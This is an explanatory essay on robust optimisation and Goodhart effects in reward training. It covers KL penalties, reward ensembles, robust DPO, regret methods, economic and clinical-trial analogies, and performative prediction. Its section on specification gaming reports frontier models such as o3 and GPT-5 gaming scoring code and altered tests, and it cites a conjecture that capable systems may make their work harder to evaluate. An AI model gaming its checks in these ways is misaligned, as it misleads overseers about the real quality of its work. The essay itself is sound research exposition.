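Even a well-chosen radius can admit distributions that nobody expects to encounter. In the newsvendor's worst case, demand is always exactly 88 or 135. Sagawa and colleagues warn that broad divergence sets can produce models that sacrifice performance on likely distributions to prepare for implausible ones. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) observes that a worst-case guarantee is also of little use if the best achievable worst-case cost is very large.

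Extreme caution can lead to ordinary decisions. Kuhn and colleagues describe a result on investors who protect themselves against all distributions of returns in a Wasserstein ball. As the ball's radius grows without limit, the best portfolio divides the money equally among all the assets, as many investors already do. But this portfolio ignores the data, which is a serious drawback if the data are informative.

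Researchers usually answer the criticism that worst-case distributions are implausible by giving the adversary less freedom. In another investment problem that Blanchet and colleagues describe, each change to an asset's past returns counts towards a limit on the adversary, and it counts for less if the options market expects the asset to be volatile. The adversary can therefore change the returns of risky assets more than those of safe ones. DRO produces the worst distribution along with the decision, so analysts can also inspect that distribution and, if it looks absurd, shrink or reshape the set.

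Restricting the adversary to predefined groups is a stronger version of the same reply, but it works only if someone has foreseen the relevant shift. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO could keep its worst-group accuracy high even when the groups were imperfectly specified. But no mixture of existing groups can contain a new kind of case, such as a 500-word answer when every group contains only shorter answers.

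## Training against uncertain rewards: KL penalties, pessimism and regret

Distributionally robust optimisation usually deals with uncertainty about which cases will arise. Similar mathematics can protect a policy against errors in the reward when developers are unsure of the reward itself. The usual KL penalty is a form of robust optimisation, so many developers already use a method of this kind.

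### The KL penalty as a lower bound on true reward

Liu and colleagues give the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy far from the reference may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality makes this argument precise. Let r̂ be the proxy reward, r the true reward, and h = r̂ − r the amount by which the proxy overrates an answer. Applying the inequality to h/β gives

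KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_π[h]/β − log E_ref[e^(h/β)],

where E_π and E_ref are averages over answers from the trained policy and the reference policy. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β log E_ref[e^(h/β)].

If the exponential average E_ref[e^(h/β)] is at most 1, the last term cannot lower the bound, so the penalised proxy reward is a lower bound on the true reward for every policy π. The error h = β log(π/π_ref) has an exponential average of exactly 1 and makes the bound an equality. Maximising the penalised reward therefore gives the policy with the best worst-case true reward over all errors that meet the condition.

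If an error averages zero under the reference policy without being zero everywhere, its exponential average is above 1, so the last term lowers the bound. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the reduction is half a point at β = 1 and 5 points at β = 0.1. The reduction is the same for every policy, so it weakens the guarantee but doesn't change which policy has the highest bound.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent built their theory of robust control on the same duality. Their decision maker distrusts a model of the economy and plans against an imagined opponent who can distort it, subject to a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the distorted model and the original. In reward training, the opponent distorts the reward instead, and the divergence measures how much the policy has changed. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans,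 Genewein and colleagues, 2022) analyses this version for decisions over many steps, building on Ortega and Lee's work on single decisions. In the worst case, the opponent reduces the reward of each answer by β log(π/π_ref), so the reduction is largest for the answers whose probability training has raised by the largest factor.

Take the earlier reward model, which is exact except on one strange answer that scores 10 but is worth 0. The reference policy gives that answer once in 10,000 responses. Suppose half of the other answers are worth 5 and half are worth 0, so the reference policy's average reward is 2.5.

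| β | Share of strange answers after training | Average true reward | Reward guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 4.61 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 4.82 | 3.18 |
| 0.5 | 81.5% | 0.92 | 0.10 |

Lowering β from 2 to 1 improves the policy slightly, but lowering it to 0.5 ruins it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives an exact formula for the loss from training on a proxy, and this loss depends on exp(error/β). An overestimate of 10 points multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 22,000 at β = 1 and by about 485 million at β = 0.5.

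The penalty cannot handle errors whose exponential average is infinite. If large errors follow a power law, the average is infinite for every β, so they fall outside the protected set however strong the penalty is. This agrees with the earlier theorem that a KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. If errors follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the average is finite only when β is larger than m. When a reward model's scores are bounded, the average is always finite, but it can be so large that the bound is useless.

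The bound applies to any policy, even if training has not fully optimised it, which is useful because common algorithms fall well short of the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest achievable reward at each KL divergence in a summarisation task and a safety task. PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt) all achieved substantially lower rewards. Best-of-n came close to the limit, but at the largest divergences it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt.

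### Reward ensembles

A KL penalty is the same for a given change in the policy whether or not the reward model is reliable there. To look for the unreliable regions, developers can train an ensemble of several reward models and check where their scores disagree. They can then train the policy to maximise the average score, the median, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five reward models. In some, the models differed only in the random seed for the final training on preferences. In others, they also came from separate pretraining runs. Models from different pretraining runs had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but when each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time.

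Ensembles of reward models from separate pretraining runs worked best. In a summarisation task, best-of-n selection with such an ensemble beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data scored the results, so its scores may contain some of the same errors.

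No ensemble of reward models removed the errors that all its members shared. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about 50% of answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and a policy trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy far from the data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

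Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved a theorem consistent with this result. If reward models are independent draws from the same training process, then as the ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be after training on the process's average reward model. The gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models. A larger ensemble therefore brings the policy closer to the performance of one trained on the true reward if the average model is correct, but it also reproduces any bias in that model more precisely.

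In the wordy assistant example, disagreement between the reward models can't reveal such a bias. Suppose each model estimates the rater's score for an answer of ℓ hundred words as aℓ − ℓ², and the estimates of a have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average score gives 4.7ℓ − ℓ², which peaks at 235 words. With a faultless rater, the estimates would have a mean of 4 and the same spread, and the cautious score would peak at 185 words instead of the ideal 200. The models disagree by 0.3ℓ in both cases, so developers can't tell from the disagreement which rater they have. Collecting more ratings from the biased rater makes the answers worse, because if the standard deviation falls to 0.02, the chosen length rises from 235 words to 249.

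### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak and recommend penalising the χ² divergence, as Laidlaw and colleagues also do. The penalty is βC(π), where C(π) is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own answers. By the earlier bound, a proxy with a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's answers misjudges the average reward of π by at most ε√C(π). This quantity is never more than βC(π) + ε²/(4β), so

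E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − βC(π) − ε²/(4β).

The penalised proxy is again a lower bound on true reward, up to a constant, but the bound now requires only a limit on the root-mean-square error. An error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ has a finite root-mean-square value, so the bound holds for it with this penalty, whereas no KL penalty gives such a bound.

The stronger penalty also gives a better guarantee on regret. Let π* be any policy that developers might have wanted instead. The trained policy has at least as high a penalised score as π*, so its true reward falls short of that of π* by at most

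ε√C(π*) + βC(π*) + ε²/(4β),

which equals 2ε√C(π*) for the best choice of β. The earlier bound for training without a penalty also has a term for the trained policy, which can be enormous. With the penalty, it is enough for the reference policy to cover π* well.

In the example with the strange answer, ε is 0.1 and C(π*) is 2 for a policy that writes only good answers, so the regret is at most 0.28. The best β for this bound is about 0.035. The trained policy then writes the strange answer 0.7% of the time and earns 4.96 on average. With a KL penalty, no choice of β gives an average above 4.86.

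Huang and colleagues obtain such a policy with a small change to DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and limiting extreme values. Their bound on regret is proportional to √(C(π*)/n) for n comparisons. For ordinary DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the policy that the data cover worst.

The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network can express the best penalised policy. The bound contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards, which is about 400 when R is 3. The best β depends on C(π*), which developers don't know. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can give this kind of guarantee for general preferences, which need not come from a single reward.

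### Robust preference training

Another approach keeps the penalty unchanged and protects against changes in the comparisons. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) choose the policy that minimises the worst average DPO loss over all distributions of comparisons close to the training data. One version measures closeness by KL divergence and the other by Wasserstein distance. Xu and colleagues are mainly concerned with users whose preferences differ from the raters', for example because they live in another region.

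They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on preferences generated by one reward model, then evaluated them on different rewards. Both robust versions of DPO did better than standard DPO when the rewards changed. They also proved that, for policies that are log-linear in known features, the error in the estimated parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons.

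In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) proved that the same two methods can reach the usual n^(−1/2) rate, at which halving the error takes four times as much data. The slower rate was therefore a limitation of the earlier proof. Their new algorithm, which fits differences in reward by least squares, outperformed earlier robust methods on mixtures of preferences that were absent from training.

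Robust preference training can conflict with protection against wrong labels. In a KL set, the worst-case distribution multiplies the weight of each comparison by exp(loss/τ). With τ = 1, the multiplier for a comparison that strongly contradicts the model (a reward gap of −5) is about 130 times as large as for one that fits it (a gap of +2). Hölder-DPO gives the contradicting comparison almost no weight. The extra weight is useful if the comparison comes from a minority of users who will matter more after deployment, but harmful if the rater clicked the wrong button.

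If 10% of the wordy assistant's raters ignore length, the worst-case reweighting of the data may give them more influence. But if every rater rewards length, every reweighting contains the same bias.

### Worst-case regret

The most direct approach is to define a set of plausible rewards and choose the policy with the highest value under the worst of them. Such a policy can be very conservative. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) instead minimise worst-case regret. A policy's regret under a given reward is the difference between its value and that of the best policy for that reward. If a reward scores every answer poorly, every policy has low value but little regret.

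Suppose an opponent can change the proxy scores for a prompt by a total of δ points. To lower the policy's value, the opponent takes all δ points from its most likely answer, which gives

worst value = E_π[r̂] − δ · maxᵢ πᵢ.

To increase its regret, the opponent adds all δ points to an answer that the policy neglects, which gives

worst regret = δ + maxᵢ(r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − E_π[r̂].

For three answers with proxy scores of 5, 4 and 0, the best policies are:

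| Budget δ | Best worst-case value | Best worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 67%, 33%, 0% |
| 10 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 53%, 43%, 3% |

With a budget of 10, the policy that protects its value gives a third of its probability to an answer that scores 0, because it has to spread its probability evenly to avoid making any favoured answer the target. The policy that minimises regret gives that answer only 3%, because even a large increase in the answer's score would barely make it better than the others. The average proxy score is 3.0 for the first policy and 4.4 for the second.

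Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all answers correctly, the regret policy is worth at least as much as the value policy, even when the sizes of the scores are wrong. If the ranking is wrong, the value policy can be better. Suppose the wordy assistant chooses between a 250-word answer with a proxy score of 6.25 and a 200-word answer with a proxy score of 6, under a budget of 0.5. The regret policy writes the longer answer 75% of the time and the value policy 50% of the time. The shorter answer is actually better for the user, so the regret policy is worth 3.81 on average and the value policy 3.88.

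To train a language model, Wang and colleagues add to GRPO a bonus for answers that have a high proxy score but that the policy rarely writes. The budget δ grows as the policy moves away from the reference, because the Donsker-Varadhan inequality allows a larger average error at a larger KL divergence. They trained a half-billion-parameter model and used a separate reward model as the gold standard. The table gives each method's highest gain in gold score, averaged over five runs.

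| Method | Peak gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler bonus | 1.17 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Only the full version of the regret method, which spreads the bonus over several answers and adjusts the budget, came first. A simpler version, which gives the bonus to a single answer, did slightly worse than PPO and GRPO. Both ensembles also did worse than PPO and GRPO, unlike in the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, so the benefit of an ensemble seems to depend on the setup. At the full version's peak, the proxy score had risen by 2.53, so it still overstated the gain by 1.10 points. The training objective contained no explicit KL penalty, so the experiment does not show whether regret training is better than the usual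 KL penalty.

### When the true reward lies outside the protected set

All these guarantees require the true reward to lie within some distance of the proxy, and we can't establish that from the training comparisons alone. In the guarantee by Huang and colleagues, ε shrinks with more data because they assume that the raters' choices follow the true reward. The rater in the wordy assistant example gives a bonus for length, so ε would approach the size of that bonus instead of zero.

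Wang and colleagues set their initial budget by comparing the proxy with a stronger reward model on a small set of answers from the starting policy. They also used a stronger reward model to tune their other settings. Such a model can reveal a bias in the proxy only if it doesn't share that bias, and the initial comparison doesn't cover answers the policy gives after training begins. The budget's later growth depends on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved but not whether the proxy is wrong about its new answers.

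A protected set can contain the true reward without identifying it. In the example with 200 and 250 words, a budget of 0.5 is just large enough to include the true rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice. Neither robust policy writes the better answer more than half the time, because the set also contains rewards under which the longer answer is much better.

### The price of pessimism

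A KL penalty limits improvement when the proxy correctly favours a large change. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that developers want the policy to move away from the reference policy when they can be confident of an improvement. Suppose the wordy assistant's reference policy writes answers whose lengths are normally distributed, with a mean of about 100 words and a standard deviation of 25 words. The table shows the average length after KL-penalised training and, in brackets, the average worth to the user.

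| Penalty | Biased rater | Faultless rater |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 117 words (3.25) | 111 words (3.15) |
| β = 1/16 | 200 words (3.98) | 167 words (3.87) |
| None | 250 words (3.75) | 200 words (4.00) |

With the biased rater, a penalty of 1/16 happens to cancel the bias almost exactly. With a faultless rater, the same penalty loses 0.13 points. A penalty of 1 keeps the answers short in both cases but prevents most of the possible improvement over the reference policy, which is worth 2.94. Developers can't choose the best penalty from the ratings if they don't know which rater they have.

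In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the worst-case value method gained about a third less than PPO at its peak. It had also moved slightly further from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 33 compared with PPO's 27, so its smaller gain did not come from staying close to the reference. In their theory, as the budget grows, the method moves towards giving every answer the same probability, so it can lose quality without staying close to the reference.

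The best evidence on the KL penalty is still the experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which training without the penalty and stopping earlier would have worked about as well as using it.

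## When the measured system responds to the measure

Penalties and worst-case calculations start from some relationship between the proxy and the target and limit the damage from flaws in that relationship. Using a proxy can also change the relationship. People who know how they will be judged may change their behavior, and a treatment may interfere with the test that evaluates it. The earlier relationship can then fail even for cases that nobody selected.

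### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to target the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income. Britain had changed its methods in 1971, and Charles Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) describes the experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy". At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart had remarked that any regularity seen in past data tends to break down when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

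In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that he meant the law as a humorous aside, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. By 1975, many relationships between money and income had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that central banks had targeted. The oil shock and high inflation could explain a general decline, but not why the targeted measures did worst. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* describes a study of several countries in which Andersen also found that targeted measures behaved differently from the others.

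Luck could explain part of the pattern Goodhart observed. If a central bank picks the steadiest of several relationships, some of that steadiness is probably chance, so the chosen relationship should deteriorate most even if nobody responds to the target. Goodhart's observation is therefore weaker evidence of a response than it first appears. The popular version of his law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997 and is stronger than the original, which described only a tendency.

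The psychologist Donald Campbell argued similarly of social programmes in the 1970s that the more decisions depend on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. A school programme in Texarkana, in the southern United States, paid contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to specific test questions. The scores became a worse guide to what pupils knew, and the teaching got worse too. Campbell still thought tests could be valuable where teachers aimed at general competence. He acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

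In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas explained why we should expect such relationships to shift. The equations in an economic model summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. A new policy changes those expectations, so it changes the equations too. A model can therefore forecast well for years under one policy and still wrongly predict the effects of another.

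One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for extra demand for its own product. Suppose every point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent, and firms expect the average inflation rate of 2%. In years with 4% inflation, output will be 1% above trend. If a government relies on this pattern and holds inflation at 4% to keep output there, firms will come to expect 4% and the gain will disappear.

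Nobody in this example falsifies a figure or tries to defeat the policy. People's responses can even make a policy more effective. Lucas considered an investment tax credit that is available for an average of one year, after an average of five years without it. Firms hurry to use the credit while it lasts, and he calculated that its effect could be about 4.5 times as large as one would estimate from an earlier analysis that treated such credits as permanent. He expected a more realistic model to give a smaller ratio.

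### Selection and response

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | The top candidate is worth less than its score |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the old relationship does not hold | A line fitted to short answers overrates a 500-word one |
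| Causal | The decision-maker's own action changes the relationship | Someone builds so many windmills that they slow the wind |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits or changes the relationship | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

Regressional and extremal failures require only selection from a fixed set of cases. Looking at unselected cases can distinguish these failures from a response to the measure. If a firm hires the top scorers on a secret test, the relationship between score and ability among all applicants stays the same, but if applicants can buy the questions, scores become less informative even in a random sample of applicants. Shrinking high scores towards the average corrects for luck, but the correction becomes outdated when applicants change how they prepare.

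Causal failures can occur without an opponent. Suppose pupils' scores on two exams are correlated, partly because both exams reward skill at taking tests. If a teacher trains all the pupils in that skill, both sets of scores may rise while the correlation between them falls. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the pupils are not necessarily worse off, though more training of the same kind may achieve less.

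In the cobra story, which may be a legend, the authorities reward a measure, and people find a way to raise it that the authorities had not considered. Reward training is similar because it changes the policy's behaviour in whatever way raises the score, whereas best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged.

### A drug that can change its own test

Statisticians who run clinical trials have faced a version of this problem. In the 1990s, researchers began to test whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. According to Fleming and DeMets, a trial that waited for symptoms or deaths could have needed more than 50,000 men. The researchers instead counted cancers found by biopsy, which cut the required number of men by a factor of three. The biopsies were done after seven years, or earlier if a doctor saw a reason.

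One reason for an early biopsy was a high level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. Finasteride affects PSA, so it could change which men had biopsies. It also shrinks the prostate and alters its texture, which could change how accurate the biopsies were. Fleming and DeMets raised both concerns before the trial's results were reported. They added that an estimated 40% of the men would never have the biopsy planned for the seventh year.

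Such effects can make a useless drug look good or bad. Suppose 20% of the men in each group have a tumour, whatever they take. On the placebo, half of the men with tumours have a PSA level high enough to lead to a biopsy. The drug lowers PSA, so only a quarter of the men with tumours who take it reach that level. If the biopsies are accurate, doctors find cancer in 10% of the placebo group and 5% of the drug group, and the drug seems to halve the risk of cancer.

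Giving every man a biopsy at the end would remove that error. But if the drug shrinks the prostate so that the needle finds 90% of tumours instead of 75%, doctors will find cancer in 18% of the drug group and 15% of the placebo group, and the same useless drug will now seem to cause cancer.

Ian Thompson and colleagues reported the real finasteride trial in 2003. Doctors found cancer in 18.4% of men on finasteride and 24.4% of men on placebo, but they found aggressive-looking tumours in 6.4% of the finasteride group and 5.1% of the placebo group. The researchers had adjusted the PSA readings of men on the drug to keep the number of biopsies similar in the two groups. This could not make the biopsies equally accurate, and later analyses attributed at least part of the excess of aggressive tumours to better detection in prostates that the drug had shrunk.

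Trials have several standard defences, and each blocks a different route by which the measurement can go wrong.

| Remedy | What it blocks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding: patients and doctors do not know who gets the drug | Changes in care, reporting or diagnosis caused by that knowledge | Physical effects of the drug on the test |
| Independent adjudication: outside experts classify the outcomes without knowing the treatment | Investigators' bias in borderline cases | Tumours that no biopsy sampled |
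| Outcomes fixed in advance | Choosing whichever result looks best afterwards | A poor choice of outcome |

Fixing the outcome in advance guards against choosing a favourable one after seeing the results. If a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test. Blinding and adjudication limit how much people's knowledge of who is taking the drug can affect the results. But finasteride lowers PSA whether or not anyone knows who is taking it, so the researchers also needed the adjusted readings and the biopsy at seven years.

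Hiding a test from an AI system is a comparable precaution, and it can stop the system from tampering with the test or copying answers from it. It gives less protection during training, because the scores steer a policy towards whatever the scoring code rewards, even if the policy never sees that code.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give this example of a prediction that influences its own outcome in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. The usual theory assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

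When D varies, there are two different ways to define a good model. A performatively stable model has the lowest expected loss on the data that it produces itself, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss after its effect on the data has been taken into account:

stable: θ_S minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

optimal: θ_O minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ).

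In their coin example, a feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X. The number ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. With squared error and μ = ε = 0.2, retraining gives

new θ = 0.2 + 0.2 × old θ, so θ runs 0, 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, … towards 0.25, while the optimal θ is 0.33.

When X = 1, the stable model predicts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the event happens only 77% of the time. The optimal model still has a lower average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated forecasts make the outcomes easier to predict. A scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts of the weather can therefore reward exaggeration when the forecast affects the event.

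Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the data distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, per unit change in θ. The constant γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss in θ, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails.

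Decisions based on a cut-off can violate the condition on ε, because a tiny change in a prediction can reverse the decision. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such cut-offs are common and can leave no stable model. Suppose a navigation app recommends a side road whenever it predicts a trip of less than ten minutes, and the trip takes 5 minutes without the extra traffic and 15 minutes with it. If the app predicts less than ten minutes, it sends drivers to the road and the trip takes 15, but if it predicts ten or more, the extra traffic never comes and the trip takes 5.

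Even when retraining converges, the resulting model can be poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case where retraining reliably converges to the worst model. In a simple version, the loss is θ²/2 − θz, and using the model makes every observation z equal to 0.6θ. Each retraining then multiplies θ by 0.6, so θ approaches zero. But the deployed model's loss is θ²/2 − 0.6θ² = −0.1θ², which is highest at zero.

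The wordy assistant can reach a bad stable point too. Suppose its rater gives a bonus of one point per hundred words when answers are usually 100 words long. As answers get longer, the rater comes to expect the length, and the bonus per hundred words rises by half a point for each hundred words added to the usual length. If developers keep retraining, the length goes from 100 words to 250, 288, 297 and finally 300. At that point the reward model matches the rater exactly and retraining changes nothing, but an answer is worth 3 points to the user, down from 3.75 after the first round.

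Miller and colleagues suggest estimating how the data respond to the model, then taking that response into account when optimising. Lucas proposed much the same for economic policy, but thought it feasible only if governments follow stable rules that people understand. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, analyse people who can alter the inputs to a prediction at a cost. If raising an input by m costs m²/2 and the model gives that input a slope of θ, the person gains most when m = θ, which inflates the prediction by θ². With several inputs, the bias is the sum of the squared slopes, the same quantity that ridge regression, a standard method, penalises. If the cost depends on the percentage change instead, this penalty is no longer appropriate.

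Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution of data. This may be reasonable for a bank with many new customers, but it is less so for a rater whose habits change over months, or for an AI system that gets better at finding flaws between rounds.

### Specification gaming in recent models

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, looked for specification gaming by models on automatically scored programming and research tasks. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it counted the runs in which a model raised its score in a way the task's designers clearly did not intend. OpenAI's o3 did so in 30% of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of 1,087 runs on a broader set of mostly software tasks. In the research tasks, the model could see the code that computed its score, which may explain part of the difference.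 When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time, so the model probably did not simply misunderstand the task.

METR had to judge which solutions counted as gaming. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini avoided most of that difficulty in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by making coding tasks impossible to complete honestly. They altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model that follows the instructions must fail, and the pass rate measures gaming directly. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version, and hiding the tests from models brought their pass rates close to zero. But a model that games an impossible task might not game one it can solve, so 76% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 gamed tests in ordinary work.

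In customer-service tests from 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that frontier models still game their tasks, and that open models do so more often after further reinforcement learning for reasoning. Comparing a model with the version it started from gives better evidence about the effect of training than comparing different companies' models. The rate of gaming depends heavily on the task and on what the model can see, so no measured percentage is a fixed property of a model.

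AI developers can also respond to a measure. In November 2026, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, Jared Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can improve a model's performance on tasks without improving its text prediction, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its models became more capable. This resembles Lucas's argument, because any past link between perplexity and ability formed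 when developers had no reason to weaken it. Anthropic has an interest in the choice of measure, since a limit that all laboratories accepted would bind it too.

### Whether the problem is new

A drug does not change in response to the endpoint used to evaluate it. Finasteride lowers PSA by the same amount whether researchers use PSA to choose men for biopsies or ignore it. Reward training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, so a flaw in the measure that raises the score tends to have more influence as training continues. This comparison suggests that AI presents statisticians with a problem that drug trials did not.

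People who are given targets do search for flaws in them, however, and economists have studied this behaviour for decades. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several duties shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to AI. Suppose a system divides its effort between two equally valuable qualities, each with diminishing returns (quality is the square root of effort), and the evaluation covers only one. If the system gives the unmeasured quality half as much weight as the measured one, it puts 80% of its effort into the measured one and loses about 5% of the achievable value. If it gives the unmeasured quality a tenth as much weight, it puts 99% of its effort into the measured one and loses 23%.

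Wang and Huang expect tools to make this worse, because evaluators must also check how the tools work together. If every pair of tools interacts, evaluators have at least 15 things to check with 5 tools and at least 210 with 20. Their conclusion that every finite evaluation distorts behaviour is too strong, because a single score that happened to equal the true value would distort nothing. Their results are theoretical and do not include an estimate of how often gaming occurs.

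Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses one model for schools, research metrics and AI. In the model, each situation has several valuable features, and the proxy covers only some of them. If resources are limited and every feature uses some of them, maximising the proxy drives the features it omits to their lowest possible levels. In his example, value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with neither feature below zero. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so value falls from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who started at x = y = 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 for someone who started at x = y = 2. Completely neglecting a valuable feature therefore does not always leave people worse off than before.

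These models support the view that the basic mechanism is old. AI training differs mainly in how much it searches. The contractors in Texarkana had limited time and a reputation to lose, whereas a training run can score millions of attempts and spread a successful exploit to every copy of the model. But developers can discard a bad policy and train again, while a school cannot restore its teachers to an earlier state. Developers can also examine the reward model. Wang and Huang propose using its sensitivity to each quality to predict which qualities a policy will neglect, although this requires an independent estimate of how much people value each one.

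A larger difference would arise if AI systems made evaluation less effective. Wang and Huang distinguish a system that shifts its effort within a fixed evaluation from one that puts effort into making its work harder to evaluate. They conjecture that the second strategy becomes worthwhile beyond some level of ability, so a more capable system could leave its users worse off. They have only a partial argument for this. Campbell's examples show that people corrupt the measures used to judge them, but not that such a threshold exists.

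*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, argues that researchers should study feedback instead of correlation. Its example is the Watt governor, which adjusts an engine's steam supply to match demand. Optimising a surrogate also relies on feedback, and is useful only while improvements in the surrogate match improvements in the target.

The wordy assistant shows why correlation can be a poor guide. For answers spread evenly between 50 and 250 words, the rater's original score has a correlation of 0.98 with the value to the user. Yet between 200 and 250 words, the value falls as the score rises. A developer who compared the change in score with the change in value after each small step would see them start to move in opposite directions at 200 words, provided the measure of value did not come from the same rater.
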